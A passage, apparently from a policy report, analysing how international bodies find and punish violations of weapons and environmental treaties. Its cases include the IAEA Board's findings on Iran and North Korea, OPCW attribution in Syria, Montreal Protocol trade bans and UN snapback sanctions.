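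It is less clear how much obstruction amounts to refusal. Blix later led the UN's inspections in Iraq, where government minders followed his teams by car. When a television interviewer asked what he would report to the Security Council, he replied that one flat tyre on a minder's car was an accident, but two or three on the same trip might be serious. Asked where he would draw the line, he said "somewhere between one and two". A finding based on obstruction also does not establish why the state obstructed inspectors, as was the case in Iraq.

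The case against Syria shows how the test works when evidence is incomplete. In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, and the Syrian government cleared the site and obstructed the investigation. In 2011 the IAEA's staff could say only that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the new authorities led inspectors to two sites in August 2026. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, then said Syria had secretly built a nearly complete reactor that could have made material for weapons. This confirmed the Board's finding 15 years after it was made.

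### The cases

| State | Decision | Votes for, against, abstaining | Main grounds | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Finding, July 1991 | Large majority | Secret enrichment programme | 1991 |
| Romania | Finding, June 1992 | No vote; chairman's statement | 100 mg of plutonium separated in 1985 | 1992, for information |
| North Korea | Finding, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Doubtful plutonium figures; refused inspection | 1993 |
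| Libya | Finding, March 2004 | Consensus | Secret weapons programme, since abandoned | 2004, for information |
| South Korea | No finding, November 2004 | No vote | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | None |
| Egypt | No finding, 2005 | No vote | Undeclared material, experiments and facilities | None |
| Iran | Finding, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Nearly two decades of undeclared work | February 2006, by 27–3–5 |
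| Syria | Finding, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Undeclared reactor | 2011 |
| Iran | Finding, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Unexplained uranium at undeclared sites | September 2026, by 23–3–8 |

The finding against Syria passed with the support of fewer than half of the Board's members, because abstentions did not count. In 2015, Findlay took the falling number of votes in favour as evidence that the Board was becoming more political. But the two recent votes on Iran do not continue the decline, and some of the cases were stronger than others. Politics still clearly affects the votes. India voted against Iran in September 2005 while seeking American approval for a nuclear trade deal, and members of the US Congress had made clear that they were watching how it voted.

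### North Korea's refused inspection

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took dust samples from the plant at Yongbyon to check. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples indicated several separations over several years, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it admitted.

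The waste from the process could have settled the matter. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores near the plant, which North Korea had tried to disguise. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. The Board saw the photographs in a closed session and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea instead announced that it was leaving the treaty.

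On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Only China and Libya voted against. The Board reached its finding less than two months after the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites, largely because the request was specific and the refusal was unambiguous. But the finding did not get inspectors into the sites, and the IAEA is not known to have demanded a special inspection against a state's wishes since. The special inspection in Romania in 1992 took place at the Romanian government's request.

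### Iran and the postponed reports

Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Statute sets no deadline. By November 2003 the IAEA's staff had described many years of secret nuclear work in Iran. The Board waited almost two years, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran, before finding Iran in non-compliance. It took another four months to report the finding to the Security Council.

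The second case took longer. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites was non-compliance. It then put off reporting Iran at five meetings in a row to give it time to change course, according to a joint statement by the four governments that proposed the eventual resolution (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after the finding, a delay longer than the breakout time the 2015 deal was meant to secure.

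Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding, which complicated the legal position. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). Safeguards agreements let a state temporarily limit access in unusual circumstances, such as a major safety problem. But Carlson points out that the state must then promptly agree on other arrangements with the IAEA, and that no state had invoked this clause by 2022. Iran's excuse has some force for the months after the attacks, but it cannot justify the earlier failure to explain the uranium traces, on which the finding was based.

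In June 2026 the Board also stated that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). China and Russia voted against the September report and said that it lacked a legal basis. The Arms Control Association considers action by the Security Council unlikely because either country can veto a resolution (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

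### South Korea, Egypt and the charge of bias

In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent. Other scientists had separated a little under a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. Egypt had failed to report nuclear material, experiments and facilities. The Board treated both cases as serious but made no formal finding against either country.

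This restraint was reasonable because the quantities were far too small for a bomb, both governments cooperated, and inspectors found no sign of a continuing weapons programme. Carlson attributes the failures to poor training, weak regulators and a careless attitude to safeguards. The IAEA had settled similar problems quietly before. In 1981 it told the Board that it could no longer verify that fuel was not being diverted from a reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Both governments agreed to extra safeguards, and the Board never had to make a finding.

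The Board had declared Romania in non-compliance, even though Romania had separated less plutonium than South Korea and had also reported the matter itself. The difference was that Romania's new government wanted the finding, while South Korea, an American ally, worked hard to avoid one. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, wrote that the Romanian government wanted to discredit Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator overthrown in 1989. The Board could have found South Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Council for information only, as it had done with Romania and, eight months earlier, with Libya.

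The milder treatment of South Korea and Egypt compared with Iran therefore looks like sensible discretion, since Iran had hidden a much larger programme for much longer. The contrast with Romania is hard to defend on technical grounds. Carlson wants the IAEA and its members to agree on what non-compliance means. Findlay doubts that any definition would settle the borderline cases, which cause the trouble. He is probably right, but published criteria would at least oblige the Board to explain why it had departed from them.

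The Statute also lacks a procedure for clearing a state. In the late 1990s the United States resisted any suggestion that Iraq's nuclear case could be closed, because it did not want to help those who wanted to lift sanctions. The Board never formally declared Iraq compliant. In 2010 the IAEA's director general praised Iraq's cooperation in a letter, and the Council lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions that December. The Board did make a formal decision to close Syria's case, by consensus, on the same day it voted to report Iran.

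### Naming the attackers in Syria

After repeated reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014. It could establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. In August 2015 all members of the Security Council, including Russia, voted to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible.

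The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard gas. In October 2017 it concluded that the government was also responsible for releasing the sarin that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched those in an ingredient from the stockpile that Syria had handed over for destruction.

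Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on samples that others collected. The investigators had stayed away because of the danger. The objection about the samples was fair to raise, although careless handling would not easily explain the chemical match. On 24 October, two days before the report went to the Council, Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate, saying that it wanted to read the findings first. It vetoed two more extensions in November, after reading the findings, and the mechanism closed.

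Britain and its allies then took the question to a body in which no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, exceeding the required two-thirds of votes cast. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. The OPCW's director-general nonetheless set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which names those it has "reasonable grounds" to believe were responsible. This is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, but the team cannot punish anyone.

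In January 2023 the team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. It also examined Russia and Syria's claim that opponents of the government had staged the attack, and found no evidence for it. The vetoes of 2017 delayed attribution by a few years but did not prevent it.

### Russia's biological weapons complaint

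A party to the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Security Council or call a consultative meeting, which decides by consensus. Russia did both in 2022, after invading Ukraine, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had openly funded those laboratories for years under a programme to secure dangerous germs left over from the Soviet period and to detect outbreaks of disease.

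The consultative meeting in September ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all 15 of its members to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

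Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia's evidence was weak, and most governments thought so. Even so, the complaint failed in a vote by governments with a stake in the outcome, without any inspection. The United States could have vetoed the commission even if the complaint had been well founded.

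### A missile and no judge

The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and after that each side relied on its own intelligence. Complaints went to a joint commission in which neither side could outvote the other.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until 2017, and a year later it explained how it thought Russia had cheated. The treaty allowed tests of sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. The United States said Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a shorter distance. Each test looked permissible on its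 own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed. Later it said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres and made accusations of its own, chiefly that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military officers near Moscow. The United States and most of its allies stayed away, because a container does not show how far a missile can fly.

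The United States never published its flight data, probably to protect how it had obtained them. It shared intelligence with its allies, and in late 2018 NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared that Russia was in violation. The declaration persuaded few governments beyond those already inclined to believe the United States. The treaty ended in August 2019 with the dispute unresolved. Six years later, in October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729 missiles at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the American accusation was almost certainly correct.

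### Who should judge

These disputes went to bodies with very different rules for reaching a decision.

| Body | Who decides | Votes needed | Can the accused vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 35 governments | Majority of votes cast | Yes, if it has a seat |
| OPCW conference | All parties | Two-thirds of votes cast if consensus fails | Yes |
| OPCW attribution team | Appointed investigators | None | No |
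| Security Council under Chapter VII | 15 governments | Nine, without a veto | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Biological weapons consultations | Parties attending | Consensus | Yes |
| INF commission | United States and Russia | Agreement of both | Yes |

Experts are better than diplomats at deciding what happened, but governments are unlikely to let officials they cannot outvote trigger sanctions or a war. The OPCW's arrangement for Syria sensibly has investigators name the perpetrator and publish their reasons, then leaves governments to decide how to respond. Governments can still do nothing, but the investigators' conclusion is already public. The IAEA's staff leave the verdict to governments too, so a diplomatic bargain can delay both the verdict and the response. The drawback of the OPCW's approach is that its investigators become a target, and Russia has attacked their impartiality since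 the arrangement began.

Letting the accused state vote usually matters little when a board decides by majority. On a board of 35, one vote would not have changed any result in the table of cases. Under consensus or a veto, however, the accused could block a finding against itself. A treaty that keeps consensus would therefore have to exclude the accused, and even then an ally could block the finding. Majority voting prevents a single state from doing this, but a narrow majority carries less weight. The Security Council never acted on the 2011 report on Syria.

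Negotiators could also agree that a finding of non-compliance goes to the Security Council after, say, 90 days unless the Board votes to hold it back. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless its Executive Council votes in time to stop them. With a 90-day limit, Iran's case would have reached the Security Council in September 2025 instead of a year later, although China and Russia could still have vetoed any action.

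## Sanctions, from lost privileges to Security Council measures

A finding of non-compliance does little more than embarrass a state until somebody attaches a penalty to it. The mildest penalties are those that governments impose on private individuals and companies in their own countries. The harshest come from the Security Council, which can cut a country off from most of its foreign trade.

### Criminal law at home

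Treaties bind states, but a company can sell centrifuge parts and a cult can make nerve gas, as Aum Shinrikyo did before it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each party to make the treaty's prohibitions part of its own criminal law, which must apply to everyone on its territory and to its citizens abroad.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its members to outlaw private work on nuclear weapons. In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology to other countries. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan had not violated the treaty because it had never joined. That April the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. It requires every UN member, whether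 or not it has joined the weapons treaties, to outlaw private work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, guard dangerous materials and control exports. A committee collects reports on these laws and arranges help for states that lack them, but it cannot punish a state whose laws fall short.

Courts have applied such laws. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian companies that had shipped isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin, to Syria without the required licences. American prosecutors charged a woman under the chemical weapons law for smearing a toxic compound on her rival's door handle, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover ordinary local crimes.

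Domestic penalties work best on smugglers and careless exporters, because police can catch them and no government wants to defend them. Such penalties do not work when the government itself is the violator, and they may not work when the offender is a national hero, as Khan was in Pakistan.

### Syria's lost vote

A treaty body can punish a government directly by taking away its rights as a member. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows this, but the parties did not use it for 24 years, until they applied it to Syria in April 2021, according to The Trench, a disarmament blog.

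In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons behind three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these. The conference of all parties then voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against.

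Syria lost the rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation, according to OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). It could still attend meetings, and it kept all its duties. The government had gassed its own citizens, and the vote it lost was one of 193. In February 2017, its opponents had sought a harsher penalty, Security Council sanctions over the use of chlorine in Syria, but Russia and China vetoed them.

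Bashar al-Assad's government kept obstructing the inspectors until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites and records, but Syria's rights remained suspended for another 19 months. Under the original decision, Syria would regain them only after the director-general reported that it had completed all three measures. In November 2025 the parties allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights earlier in view of "any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this sets no precedent.

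The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, although Syria had not met the original condition. Ten days earlier, 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, a commentary on the website of the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Work on these questions continues. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria under verification since 2014, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

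Reuters (2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic but also as a political signal. The events support "largely symbolic" better than "political signal", since Syria changed its conduct only when its government changed. Relaxing the condition was still sensible, because the new government was handing over its predecessor's secrets and would have had less reason to continue if the parties had kept treating it like the old one.

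Members can also take away a privilege without finding that anyone broke the rules. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW Executive Council by a single vote in a 2023 election. It failed to regain the seat in November 2026, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). An election needs no evidence or legal argument, so it is easy to use but also easy for a government to dismiss as politics.

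The threat of losing privileges deters only states that value them. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board cut off most technical assistance to North Korea because the country had obstructed inspectors. North Korea left the agency three days later.

### Trade and money in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol makes membership worth much more money by banning trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties. The ban on imports took effect in 1990 and the ban on exports in 1993. Parties also stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals from non-parties. They could exempt a non-party that proved it was keeping to the protocol's limits.

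A made-up example shows why such a ban can lead nearly every country to join. Suppose switching to substitutes costs a country 4 a year, while losing its trade in these goods with the whole world would cost it 10. If states with 20 percent of the market have joined, staying out costs the country 2 in lost trade and saves it 4, so it stays out. Once states with more than 40 percent have joined, it does better to join, and its membership then raises the cost of staying out for the rest. The negotiators understood this principle. The protocol could take effect only after states that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it.

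Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main controlled chemicals, suited this method because a few companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont alone made about a quarter. Nearly all the big makers were in countries that joined early, so countries that stayed out could not easily switch to another supplier. The makers also expected to sell the substitutes, and the ban protected them from cheap competition from countries outside the treaty. If hundreds of small workshops in dozens of countries had made CFCs, outsiders could have traded among themselves, and customs officers would have had far more to watch. Smuggling was still a serious problem. In the mid-1990s, American officials reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among the contraband entering through Miami.

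The threat worked less well on China and India, which were large enough to make their own CFCs. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had created the Multilateral Fund for poorer countries in 1990. The protocol also gave these countries ten more years to meet the limits. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion to the fund. Its governing committee has seven members from rich countries and seven from poor ones, and if they cannot agree, a decision needs a majority in each group. The fund also makes punishment easier, because a government that receives money each year can lose it.

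When a party misses a target, the procedure usually starts with help. Another party, the secretariat or the failing party itself can bring the case to a committee of ten parties, which looks for the cause and recommends a plan. The meeting of all parties then decides whether to assist the party, caution it or suspend its treaty rights, including the right to trade.

In 1995 Russia reported that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production the following year. The parties agreed to recommend foreign aid, but only if Russia reported its progress, and they restricted its CFC exports to certain other former Soviet republics. Russia protested against the restriction. It closed its last CFC plants with foreign money at the end of 2000, almost five years late. Russia could not afford the change without help, as the management school of compliance would expect, and the aid came with conditions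 and a trade restriction, as the enforcement school would recommend.

### CFC-11 and the illegal foam factories

CFC-11 was a harder test of the system, because this time the producers hid. Manufacturers had used the gas to blow insulating foam. Parties had reported almost no production since 2006, and a worldwide ban took effect in 2010. In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain this, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

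The measurements pointed to eastern Asia but could not locate the source more precisely. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies it had contacted, in ten provinces, had admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper. In 2019 a second team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

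China sent inspectors to foam and chemical plants and tightened its controls, but reported finding far less illegal production than the measurements implied. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined an insulation company and jailed its head for using CFC-11. Global emissions had already fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly back to their earlier level, and emissions from eastern China had fallen too.

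The parties never formally found China in non-compliance or suspended its right to trade. Exposure and Chinese police work were enough, probably because the government had much more to lose than it could gain from a few foam makers' savings. The Multilateral Fund had earlier approved $150 million to close China's CFC plants, and it was still paying for other conversions there.

The violation was also unusually easy to detect. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the globe, so laboratories in several countries could each measure it without asking anyone for access. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its publication. That delay set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but five years would be far too long for a technology with a breakout time of months.

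### North Korea and the growing list of bans

The Security Council can impose trade restrictions on any state. Those it has imposed on North Korea since 2006 are among its heaviest. The table lists the main steps.

| Resolution | After | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms exports; searches of suspect cargo; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
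| 2094, March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Blocks on banking and cash that could help the weapons programmes |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports; bans on gold exports and aviation fuel |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Yearly cap on coal exports |
| 2371, August 2017 | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | Full bans on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
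| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports; no new permits for workers abroad |
| 2397, December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to go home within two years |

For the first ten years, the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea mostly targeted weapons, the people who built them and luxury goods for the elite. The Council began to restrict the industries the country relied on for income only in 2016, when North Korea had already tested at least four nuclear devices. China, North Korea's main trading partner, feared a collapse on its border and agreed to each step only after another provocation.

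The later measures did hurt North Korea. South Korean estimates put its official exports at about $2.8 billion in 2016 and $240 million in 2018, a fall of more than 90 percent. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle nuclear facilities at Yongbyon in return for an end to the main economic sanctions from 2016 and 2017. President Trump thought the offer too small, and the talks failed. Kim's offer suggests that the sanctions gave the United States something to bargain with, but they did not make him give up weapons he already had.

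### Monitoring after the Russian veto

Sanctions need monitoring too, because trading companies and foreign governments can break them as easily as the target can. The panel created in 2009 had eight experts, including a Chinese and a Russian, who traced ships, bank accounts and front companies and published their findings. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

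Russia said the sanctions had become outdated and wanted the Council to set an end date for them. It was also receiving North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, a trade that it had voted to ban and that the panel was investigating. Its veto left the sanctions in force but ended the panel that reported who was breaking them.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. Its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers North Korean workers whom other countries should have sent home by 2019. The team warned 35 countries before publication and printed substantive replies. According to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, between 35,600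 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. They earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and their government took most of it.

These wide ranges show how little outsiders can see. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives only the top of the range, about 100,000. The team relies on information from its member governments and on published material. It can publish without Chinese or Russian consent, so it avoids the bargaining that slowed the old panel. But it consists only of the United States and its partners, so North Korea can call it hostile, and governments that distrust the United States have an excuse to ignore it.

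National sanctions have filled part of the gap. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU measures against North Korean cyber operations and labour exports, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Such measures can deter banks that need dollars or euros, but they have little effect on a Russian arms factory already under Western sanctions.

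### How snapback works

In both the North Korean and the Syrian case, a state that wanted to prevent a penalty only had to stop the Council from acting. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal reversed this. They wanted to lift UN sanctions, but the Western governments feared that a Russian or Chinese veto would prevent their return if Iran cheated. Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, set up the following procedure:

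1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the commitments. A 30-day clock starts.
2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution. Like other Council decisions of substance, it needs nine votes and no veto.
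4. If the Council has not adopted it within 30 days, the earlier sanctions resolutions apply again in full.

A veto normally blocks sanctions, but France, for instance, could have restored them alone by filing a complaint and then vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. Iran obtained some protection in return, since restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed lawfully in the meantime, and the arrangement would expire on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used it.

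The United States made the first attempt in August 2020, two years after President Trump left the deal. The procedure prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions but did not settle who could invoke it. The United States argued that it still could because Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the claim, the Council's president declined to proceed, and almost no government accepted Washington's announcement that the sanctions were back.

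### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had no such problem, because they had never left the deal. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the expiry date. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran returned to negotiations, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium.

South Korea, as Council president, proposed the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. It failed, with Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria in favour, nine members against, and Guyana and South Korea abstaining. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, the evening of 27 September in New York.

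Both resolutions received only four of the nine votes they needed, so no veto decided either outcome. The reversed rule mattered because Britain and its partners did not need Russia or China to agree.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result and argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also now argue that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule. Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, as saying that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, and Iran agrees. The European reading seems stronger, because the resolution requires only a complaint by a participant and 30 days without a new resolution. But no court is going to decide the question, and Russia and China, which reject that reading, both hold vetoes in the Council.

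China and Russia have used the Council's procedures to keep the restored sanctions on Iran from working. The sanctions committee has no chair and cannot meet, and in April 2026 the two countries rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate expired on 26 September, before the panel had any members.

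Governments therefore differ in whether they apply the sanctions. The measures formally freeze assets, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, and Britain insists that they bind every UN member. The day after the UN sanctions returned, the European Union restored them along with its own. Japan also applied them, and Turkey froze the assets of people and organisations on the UN's list. Russia and China openly decline to apply them. Russia is one of Iran's main military partners, so its refusal greatly weakens the arms embargo. With no working committee or panel, the UN keeps no reliable record of what the remaining members do. France has said that it will study how to enforce the sanctions, and NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea, as one possibility.

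Snapback also did little to deter Iran. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States had left and restored its own sanctions. Those sanctions already kept most Western companies and banks away, so the return of UN sanctions would do Iran only modest extra harm. The Europeans could use snapback only once, and only in full. They hoped to save the deal and feared that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they held snapback back for six years, until its expiry date forced them to decide whether to use it.

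On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and Iran warned that snapback would end the arrangement. Iran formally ended it that November, after the IAEA's Board passed another critical resolution. The inspectors might not have got far anyway, but the sanctions gave Iran a reason to keep them out and left the Europeans with nothing further to threaten.

### Fixing the penalty in advance

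Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted to remove the delay before the first sanctions as well. *Safeguards Noncompliance* (Goldschmidt 2010) called the response to violations the weakest link in efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He proposed that the Security Council agree on the consequences before it knew who the next violator would be.

Goldschmidt (2008) proposed a standing resolution under Chapter VII that would not name any country. If the IAEA found a state in non-compliance, that state would have to stop enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and accept a temporary protocol giving inspectors wider powers, until the IAEA had resolved the case. Goldschmidt (2010) proposed a harsher version for Iran alone. If Iran produced highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty,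 a list of strong sanctions would apply without another vote. He acknowledged that the Council had never adopted such a resolution.

One argument for adopting the standing resolution in advance is that China may be more willing to approve a rule about an unnamed future violator than a penalty for North Korea. A known penalty also raises q, the chance that punishment follows detection. In the earlier example of strong monitoring and a weak response, raising q from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise pq from 0.18 to 0.54, above the threshold of 0.25.

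The Council once came close to such a commitment. In Resolution 2397 of December 2017, it said it "will take action" to cut North Korea's oil supply further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022, and the United States proposed a smaller oil quota, which China and Russia vetoed that May. They could do so because the resolution still required another vote before the Council acted, the step Goldschmidt wanted to eliminate.

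American law offers better evidence on truly automatic penalties. A 1994 act required the president to cut off aid, military sales and credit to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. India did so in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. Pakistan saw this and still tested its own bombs two weeks later. In July, Congress exempted credit for food exports because American farmers wanted to keep selling wheat to Pakistan. It then gave the president power to waive other sanctions, and President Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, when he needed both countries' help after the attacks on New York and Washington. The certainty of punishment did not deter two governments that considered their security at stake, and the United States dropped the sanctions when they conflicted with its other interests.

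Automatic penalties can also distort the finding that triggers them. When the IAEA's Board gave North Korea a last chance in February 1993, it avoided the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report the case to the Security Council. If the word also set off sanctions, diplomats would have more reason to avoid it. They would probably have fought harder over South Korea's small experiments in 2004, for which a fixed list of sanctions would have been absurd. Goldschmidt's plan for Iran reduces this problem, since highly enriched uranium is a measurable trigger. Iran would have set it off by April 2021 at the latest, when it began enriching to 60 percent, more than four years before the Europeans acted. But with a clear line, a government also knows how far it can go, and Iran could have accumulated large amounts of uranium enriched to just below 20 percent without crossing it.

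If sanctions last until the Council votes to lift them, any permanent member can keep them in place by veto. The United States and Britain could do this with Iraq in the 1990s. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. After that, Saddam Hussein had little to gain from further cooperation, while ordinary Iraqis suffered under the embargo.

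An expiry date would prevent a permanent member from keeping sanctions in place by vetoing their removal, but a violator's ally could then end them by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did with the mandate of the North Korea panel. A standing resolution could instead let the sanctions lapse when the IAEA certifies that the state has met a published list of conditions. The permanent members would have to give up control over when sanctions start and when they end, and they have shown no sign of agreeing to either.

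## Legal and ethical criteria for using force

A state that breaks a weapons treaty keeps its legal protection against attack. A finding of non-compliance can lead to sanctions, but other states may use force against the violator only if the UN Charter allows it. The Charter's rules on force concern attacks and threats to peace, whether or not a state has broken a treaty.

### What the UN Charter allows

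Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Lawyers generally accept two exceptions.

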